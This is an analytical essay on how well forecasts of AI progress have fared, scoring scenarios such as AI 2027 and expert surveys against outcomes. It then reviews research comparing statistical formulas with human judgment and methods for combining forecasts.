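A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the 33% meant five problems out of fifteen. Four earlier systems had solved one problem each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by any system only from three to five. On a test this small, a system that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in twenty. Still, Todd gives a best LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps on a different set of problems, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the forecast's error.

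The experts forecast a rise from 14% to 33% over four years, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. On FrontierMath, the best systems gained about 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026, which is more than ten times as fast. Scores rise more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others, but that probably can't explain such a large difference.

Todd traced his low forecasts to a related mistake. He hadn't appreciated that moving from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as moving from 10% to 20%, so he expected too little from systems with low scores. In early 2025 he was also unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, as it did, and he often picked a number halfway between it and the old trend.

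The economic forecasts were also too low, but by less. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. The experts' time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 had almost been reached by May.

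Scoring these forecasts before they fall due biases the results toward underestimates. If someone predicts 32% for December and a system reaches 94% in September, the forecast was clearly too low. But a forecast that is too high can't be counted as wrong until December, because a better system might still appear. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss. This bias weakens Todd's claim that almost everyone expected progress to be too slow, though the FrontierMath and coding forecasts were still wrong by years.

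The largest gap between a surveyed forecast and the event was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a $1 million award offered for each of seven famous problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

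If the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* came closer. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, which works out at about 6% a year. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and original discoveries. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

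### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most model-based forecasts because it gave many figures for particular months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. In February 2026, they estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, later data had raised this estimate to roughly 75%.

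The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they grouped the predictions into categories. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider equal weighting a worse measure.

The scenario most clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The estimated effect of AI on the speed of software research was also lower than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the starting level. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The revenue gap had widened by September 2026. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about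 $65 billion a year, while the scenario predicted $38 billion for the leading company.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is graded. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central simulation from the makers' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published with the scenario. That curve contained an error, but it was the one readers saw in 2025, so 0.66 is the fairer measure of what the makers told the public.

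A pace of 65–75% is a better result for *AI 2027* than it sounds, because the scenario was never meant as a middle forecast. Astral Codex Ten suggested at publication that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean progress had a four in five chance of being slower. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

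*AI 2027* and AI Digest's crowd both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, by about 10 points for mid-2025 and 7 for the end of the year. *AI 2027* was much closer on revenue, forecasting more for OpenAI alone than the crowd did for three companies combined. But it came out in April 2025, a few months after the survey, and could have used newer revenue figures.

Other forecasters who took fast progress seriously in early 2025 also overestimated it. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for an 8-hour time horizon by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, fell far short, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. A system passed 8 hours about six months after GPT-5.

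By late 2026, forecasts that extended simple trends were underestimating AI progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was ahead of the trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months of growth at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score a week or so later, so the jump wasn't confined to one company.

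### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project's more elaborate model did worse. METR's report attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's doubled pace to AI. Lifland and colleagues treated this as a speed-up of about 1.7 times, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

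A 1.7-fold speed-up would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged a closely related measure to be behind schedule.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. If METR's estimate is right, the change was in the wrong direction.

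After METR's report, the team reused its old model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. It also tried several simpler methods. The table shows the resulting dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
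| Tom Davidson's simplified model of AI improving AI | During 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help to researchers for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the help that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up progress further. In most of the surviving runs, AI also had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the team kept only runs that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that match only November.

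Filtering runs is a sound way to use new evidence if the model is right. It doesn't count the surprise against the model itself. Suppose a modeller was 90% sure of a model that gave the observation a 4% chance, and thought that some unknown better model would have given it 20%. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the first model should fall to

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.20) ≈ 64%.

The figures are invented, but they show why the February date deserves less trust than its precise method suggests. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They also relied on the simpler methods, which was a reasonable response.

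The 1.7-fold figure is a disputed estimate. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the twofold acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' systems are included. Attributing 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration to AI in the same way gives a speed-up of only 1.3-fold, which would have been closer to the model's forecast.

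In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI accounts for so much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Such a doubling would leave a factor of about 1.6 to explain if progress had become twice as fast, but only about 1.1 if it had become 1.4 times as fast, so the objection matters most if the lower estimate of acceleration is right.

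Tadepalli's other main objection is to staff's estimates of how much AI helps them. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups in people's own work reached 12-fold in October. In Greenblatt's model, even a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work speeds up overall progress only about 1.6-fold, because experiments still need computing power. Tadepalli calculated that a company with a true sevenfold speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI systems, and he doubts that the researchers would agree.

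OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current systems instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times in the researchers' own work and 1.10–1.12 times in overall progress. These figures leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, because the question used that late-2025 model as the baseline. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be somewhat higher.

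For these reasons, the under-4% forecast is probably a miss, but that isn't settled. The team's new forecast is also about 2027, so it can't be scored yet. Tadepalli adds that METR's evidence is about automating AI research. It doesn't show that an AI able to do that research would soon outperform experts in every other field, which the TED-AI forecast also requires.

### Errors of speed and errors of kind

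In most of the misses so far, forecasters correctly predicted an event, or a number that systems would reach, but got the date wrong. Such errors are fairly easy to correct. *AI 2027*, for example, would have been a good guide to 2025 if its timeline had been lengthened by half. Todd describes a similar pattern among the heads of AI companies, whose predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to eighteen months.

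Giving a forecast more time doesn't help if the event it predicts never happens. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote over a weekend in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, one perhaps run by a Christian coalition. The propaganda was milder than he feared, and the internet didn't split.

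*AI 2027* has a similar record. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies and computing power together under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. China could yet do this later, and the forecast would then have been wrong only about the timing.

Nardo's explanation is that technical progress has followed steady trends, while no comparable trend shows how a government will respond to AI. The surveys only partly support this. AI Digest's respondents expected public concern to grow about fivefold, and it grew by roughly half. But revenue, an economic quantity, grew faster than almost anyone forecast. Measures that depend directly on what AI can do, such as sales and use at work, seem to have risen as the technology improved, while those that depend on many other decisions have hardly moved. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly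 expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Economists and superforecasters did as well as anyone in predicting ordinary growth in 2026, which is a reason not to rank forecasters by benchmarks alone. But this is a weak test, because someone who expects explosive growth after full automation would have made the same prediction for 2026.

### How little has resolved

The misses on AI benchmarks are fewer than they look, because the same improvement in AI systems raises many scores at once. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, the average error is about as informative as it would be from

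n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

The XPT's AI questions favour the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. The experts gave each outcome roughly two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four were one event, rapid progress in language models, the evidence would favour them by only about 3 to 1.

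Nearly all of these questions resolved between 2023 and 2026, when AI progress sped up, so anyone who habitually guesses high would have done well on benchmarks, whether or not they understood AI well. A period of slower progress would favour people who guess low, as 2025 briefly did for those who had doubted an 8-hour time horizon.

Accuracy on near-term questions also hasn't shown whose long-term views are right. In the XPT, participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and although those who expected it later did slightly better, the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can forecast benchmark scores well and still think the scores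 have little to do with AI replacing workers.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both nearly perfect. If he has, their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor.

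## How do formulas compare with human judgment in other fields?

Few questions about AI have resolved, but researchers in other fields can compare formulas with people on hundreds of predictions whose outcomes they already know. Much of this work goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person reviews the facts of a case and forms an overall judgment. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, for example by adding up weighted test scores.

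Meehl found about 20 studies that compared formulas with human judgment, on questions such as how well students would do and whether prisoners would reoffend on parole. The formula did at least as well as the people in every study. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 and the people in 8, with little difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and they were still more accurate when the judges were experienced. Because nearly half of the pooled studies found little difference, the evidence that experts rarely beat a formula is stronger than the evidence that formulas improve accuracy by much.

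### Why crude formulas do well

Statisticians usually set a formula's weights by regression, which finds the weights that best fit past outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that much cruder weights also beat human judges. The table gives the paper's results for five studies, as correlations between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

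| Prediction | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
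| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Researchers fitted a formula to a person's own predictions and then used the formula in that person's place. The formula was more accurate than the person in all five studies. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the same weights to every application, while a person may give more weight to grades in one and to references in the next.

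The results with random weights complicate this explanation. Dawes and a colleague chose only the direction of each effect, so that higher test scores always counted in a student's favour, and drew the size of the weights at random. These formulas did about as well as the ones that imitated the judges. The judges' views on how much each fact mattered had therefore added little beyond knowing whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

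Weights matter so little because different weightings of the same facts tend to give similar predictions. Suppose two test scores, X and Y, are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. One formula is X + 2Y and another is 2X + Y. Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8, even though they give double weight to different scores. Regression can even predict worse than equal weights, because in a small sample it also fits chance patterns. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 past cases per variable before it does better than equal weights.

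People are still needed to choose the variables, even when a formula combines them better. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

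The formulas in these studies had many similar past cases to learn from, such as the 861 patients in the psychiatric study. By Dawes's rule, a regression with five variables would need 75 to 100 past cases, but a regression predicting when AGI will arrive would have none because AGI has never arrived before.

Dawes recommended equal weights because they don't require data on past outcomes. A university choosing graduate students might care most about their eventual professional success, which nobody can measure for at least 20 years. It can still add up test scores, grades and references, but the sum only ranks the applicants. Dawes defended judging formulas by correlation because most social choices mean picking the best of several options. However, a formula that made every date exactly 20 years too late would still correlate perfectly with the true dates. An AGI forecaster needs the date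 of a single event, not a ranking.

Models of AI progress also don't tolerate wrong weights as Dawes's linear formulas do. In a time-horizon extrapolation, doubling the assumed doubling time doubles the predicted wait for a given horizon. This sensitivity weakens Dawes's answer to critics who thought people might do better on distant outcomes. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should get worse faster than people. Compound growth is such a reason, because a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in a distant forecast. Doubling times of four and seven months give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 86 after five. But people's forecasts may deteriorate just as fast.

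AI forecasting also lacks quick feedback. Researchers who predict student grades get the results within a year or so and can discard a bad formula. People also need feedback to develop good judgment. Ruscio (2006) compares clinicians with Scrabble players, who become skilled through huge amounts of practice. AI forecasters can practise on benchmark scores but not on AGI. The lack of feedback is a problem for both formulas and crowds, so it is no reason to prefer the crowd.

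The remaining condition, stable relationships, holds for AI over short periods. Test scores predict grades in much the same way from one year to the next, but AI trends can shift. METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2023 than its long-run trend, and the AI Futures Model assumes a further change once AI automates research. Over two or three years, trends have been steady enough that the XPT's crowd could not beat a simple extrapolation.

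Consistency is the advantage of formulas that carries over most easily to forecasting AI progress. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave 2040 or 2057 for the same milestone depending on how the question was framed, whereas a formula gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, though that answer can still be wrong. However, most of Dawes's comparisons were with individual judges. Pooling many people's judgments already cancels some of their random inconsistency, but not the errors they share, such as the framing effect.

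### Energy technologies

The cost of energy technology is a closer parallel, because it also involves technical progress over several years. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past cost forecasts for six technologies, including solar and wind power, with actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from structured surveys, called elicitations, that other researchers carried out between 2007 and 2016. For the models, Meng and colleagues calculated what each formula would have predicted if it had been used in various past years.

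They used four methods based on two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, has costs falling by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law has them falling by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

C = aQ^(−b),

where C is the cost of a unit, Q is the number of units ever made, and a and b are constants. When Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If total production grows by 60% a year and each doubling cuts the cost by 28%, the cost falls by about 20% every year, which is also what a version of Moore's law would give.

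Each forecast had a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost about nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement of the results by an Italian climate research centre. The experts were overconfident and may still be, since their ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models'.

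Both methods' median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, because costs fell faster than the experts or past trends had implied. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, with policies and market forces advancing many technologies at once. The actual outcome may therefore fall outside the range between a model's forecast and an expert's.

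Other energy forecasts have also overestimated costs. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price reached in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be about 50% lower than specialists had predicted in 2015.

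The battery article gives its own formula-based forecast of $27 by 2050. It reports that each doubling of production cuts the price by 28% and that production grows by 60% a year. At those rates, the price would fall from $100 to $27 after four doublings, or about six years, so the 2050 figure presumably assumes that growth will slow sharply. Forecasters still have to judge when a trend will end, even if the formula fits past data well.

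The same policies affected several of the six technologies, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and CMCC reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models do better in most cases. For AI, the study is most relevant to quantities that someone measures regularly. It is a reason to trust METR's trend over LEAP's experts on when AI will reach an eight-hour time horizon. It is much less relevant to the 22-year gap in AGI forecasts because, unlike a cost forecast, a date for AGI also depends on what level of the measured quantity is enough.

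Experts may do better when the question suits their skills. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that, as with the biopsies, uses a formula to combine experts' judgments. The experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising, and the formula turns the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. In tests on three technologies, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

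### COVID-19 in Germany and Poland

Pooled human judgment sometimes outperforms formulas. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) used weekly forecasts of cases and deaths collected from volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. Many of the volunteers were colleagues in infectious disease research. The study compared their pooled forecasts with two of the research team's own models and with an ensemble, the median of other teams' models.

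The scores below are for forecasts two weeks ahead. The scoring rule penalises both distance from the outcome and needlessly wide ranges. The ensemble's score is set at 1, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1 | 1 |
| Model that continues the current rate of spread | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that calculates deaths from earlier cases | – | 1.22 |

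The crowd forecast cases more accurately than the ensemble but deaths less accurately. Case numbers depend on rules, behaviour and testing, which can change abruptly. Germany announced a partial lockdown for November 2020 and tightened its testing criteria the same month. None of the forecasts predicted the peak, but the crowd adapted fastest afterwards, while the model that assumed the current rate of spread would continue predicted far too many cases. Deaths follow cases after a delay, and a model can estimate that delay and the share of patients who die more precisely than a person can by judgment alone.

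The crowd scored well but was seriously overconfident. Its 90% ranges for cases contained only 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The crowd was also very small. Most of the 32 participants made forecasts only once, and a typical forecast combined six people's predictions. The only two participants who took part every week were study authors.

Results from other epidemics are mixed. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* notes that a pooled human forecast beat computer models on two American flu seasons but did worse on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then new to the Americas, for which models had little data. A single outbreak is thin evidence, but it counts against assuming that human judgment is more accurate whenever formulas have few past cases to draw on.

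An AI trend could break as the epidemic's did, and a crowd might then adjust sooner than a model. But the COVID-19 forecasters could respond to an announced lockdown whose effect was fairly predictable, while the XPT forecasters who expected AI spending to slow relied mostly on a general belief that fast growth doesn't last.

### Broken legs

Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. In it, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an acquaintance knows he has just broken his leg. The acquaintance should ignore the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

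People see broken legs too often. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. Of its 200 errors, 20 are true broken-leg cases, and a person spots and reverses all of them. The same person also reverses 100 other predictions that seem just as clearly wrong, but the formula had 80 of those right. The first group of reversals adds 20 correct answers and the second loses a net 60, leaving 760, which is 40 fewer than the formula got alone.

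American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and in some places an algorithm advises them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happened when judges overrode it. Nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so they developed statistical methods to correct for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some people can recognise cases the algorithm gets wrong. The data come from one city, and judges elsewhere may differ.

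A formula's mistakes can also be easier to notice than a person's. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", though as far as he knew, nobody had ever found a more accurate clinician. He also thought people remember the exceptions, such as a student with a modest test score who earned a doctorate, and forget the many cases the formula got right.

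AI forecasters have met at least one real "broken leg", a fact outside a formula that justifies overriding it. This was OpenAI's announcement of o3, which gave AI Digest's later respondents information that the earlier FrontierMath scores did not contain. In 2022, several XPT teams expected a shortage of training text. That looks more like a false alarm, at least for the years since, because language models went on to exceed the tournament's forecasts.

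Lifland tends to move his model's dates later to allow for unknown errors in general, not because of a particular fact that the model lacks. The value of this correction is hard to assess. Angelova and colleagues needed records of many decisions to identify the judges whose overrides were useful, and no AI forecaster has yet overruled a model often enough for anyone to do the same.

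## What do other fields gain by combining models and judgment?

Someone who has both a formula's forecast and a person's can average the two, or show the person the formula's forecast and let them adjust it. Researchers have tried both methods in business, economics and intelligence analysis. Combining usually makes forecasts a little more accurate, and it works best when the formula and the person make different mistakes.

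### Why averaging helps

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton studied 787 guesses from a competition to estimate an ox's weight. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average guess was very close to the true weight and that the median was within nine pounds of it. Some people had guessed too high and others too low, so many of their errors cancelled.

The same thing can happen with only two forecasts. Suppose a formula predicts that a shop will sell 90 coats, the manager predicts 120, and the shop sells 100. The two errors are 10 and 20, but the average forecast of 105 is wrong by only 5. If the formula had predicted 110, both forecasts would have been too high. Their average of 115 would be wrong by 15, midway between the two errors and worse than the formula alone.

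For squared errors, such as the Brier score, averaging gives some benefit whenever the forecasts differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact identity for this:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

If two people give an event probabilities of 60% and 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their average forecast is 75%, which scores 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the distance of each forecast from 75%.

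The identity guarantees that the average beats a typical forecast, but the best forecast may still beat the average, as the 90% forecast did in this example. Averaging is most useful when nobody knows in advance which forecast will be best.

Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and much of the same information. Combining a formula with a person can therefore work better than combining two formulas, as long as the person knows something that isn't in the formula's data.

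### How much weight to give each forecast

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, calls their paper one of the seminal works on the subject. They assumed that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. The weight on the formula that minimises the squared error is then

w = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂),

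where s₁ is the spread (standard deviation) of the formula's errors, s₂ is the spread of the person's errors, and r is the correlation between the two. The person gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

The table uses a spread of 3 for the formula and 4 for the person.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the formula | Combined spread, best weights | Combined spread, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
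| 0 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.2, adding the less accurate person reduces the spread from 3 to 2.6. With a correlation of 0.8, even the best weights barely reduce it, and equal weights are worse than the formula alone.

A weight of 1.10 on the formula means a weight of −0.10 on the person. If the formula predicts 100 sales and the person predicts 110, the combined forecast is 99. The negative weight can help because, when two forecasters make nearly the same errors and one makes bigger ones, the gap between their forecasts is a clue to the direction of the shared error. The weight on the formula goes above 1 once the correlation between the two forecasters' errors exceeds s₁/s₂, which is 0.75 here. A less accurate forecast should therefore get a positive weight only if its errors are different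 enough from those of the more accurate one.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the spreads and the correlation from past errors. Simple averages often do better than averages weighted using these estimates, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues describe a competition with 1,001 data series in which a simple average beat the individual methods. In the more recent M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series against much more complicated methods.

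One explanation is that the best weights are often close to equal, so there is little to gain from estimating them, and the loss from estimation errors can easily exceed that gain. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits this explanation to Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights can vary so much that they are further from the best weights than equal weights are.

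In the example with a correlation of 0.2, the best weight on the formula is 0.67, and an estimated weight does worse than equal weights if it falls below 0.50 or above 0.85. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a forecaster needs about 14 past comparisons before estimated weights do better on average. If the spreads of the errors are 3 and 3.3 instead of 3 and 4, the best weight is 0.56 and the forecaster needs more than 100 comparisons. Even these counts hold only if neither the formula nor the person becomes more or less accurate over the period.

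For the same reason, it is hard to tell which of two sets of weights is better. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that the weights must differ by a surprisingly large amount before the difference in accuracy is meaningful, because errors in the underlying forecasts otherwise obscure it.

Equal weights are a good default for forecasts of similar quality, but a poor one if some are known to be bad.

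### Two ways to pool probabilities

Epoch AI's review used both of the main ways to pool probabilities. The linear pool averages the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool averages their log-odds. For forecasts of 1% and 50% with equal weights, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool gives about 9%.

A linear pool suits rival models when a forecaster thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which. Suppose the forecaster gives model A a 60% chance of being right and model B 40%. If the event has a 30% probability under A and 5% under B, its overall probability is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

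A logarithmic pool suits forecasters who have each weighed the evidence and are good at judging small probabilities. A careful forecaster needs strong evidence to say 1%, and a logarithmic pool gives that forecast more influence than a linear pool does. But it also gives more influence to overconfident forecasters. If one person with any weight says 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0% whatever everyone else thinks.

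Both pools can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance at first, and two people each find a separate clue that alone would raise it to 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who knew both clues would have odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, but both pools give 70%.

Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the usual formula:

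log-odds of the final forecast = d × average log-odds of the individual forecasts.

A factor d of 1 leaves the logarithmic pool unchanged. In the example, a factor of 2 gives the correct 84%. If both people had found the same clue, the correct answer would be 70%, so d should be 1.

*AIA Forecaster* extremizes the average log-odds of the AI's forecasts by multiplying it by √3, or about 1.73, a factor that the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed. On one set of questions, the Brier score was 0.1140 for a simple average of the forecasts and 0.1085 after extremizing. Superforecasters' forecasts improved most with a factor of 1.72.

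Extremizing can go wrong with rare events. Suppose an event normally has a 2% chance, and two people each find a separate clue that raises it to 5%. Together the clues raise it to about 12%. Pushing 5% away from 50% by a factor of √3 in log odds lowers it to 0.6%, even though both people found reasons to raise the probability. When the usual rate is known, extremizing should push forecasts away from that rate instead of from 50%.

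### People who adjust models

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) compared formulas with managers in five business forecasting situations. In all five, combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, by 0.09 (16%) over the better of the two, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. The paper's subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager", gives a rule that doesn't require estimating weights.

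This seems to conflict with Meehl's and Dawes's findings that people rarely improve on formulas. One likely reason for the difference is that the judges in many of those studies saw only the facts the formula used, while a manager may know about a change in fashion that isn't in the database.

Economists also adjust their models by hand. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared forecasts from three unadjusted models with those of four prominent forecasters who adjusted theirs. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall. The article also compared adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models and found that the adjustments helped more often than not, with some significant exceptions.

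In a 2009 paper, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues analyzed more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's forecast, to find out which adjustments help. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Staff probably made large adjustments for a definite reason, such as a planned promotion, and many of the small ones out of habit.

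Downward changes by staff were much more likely to improve a forecast than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction. The researchers attributed this to optimism. A company could therefore improve its forecasts by ignoring small changes and asking for a written reason for every increase.

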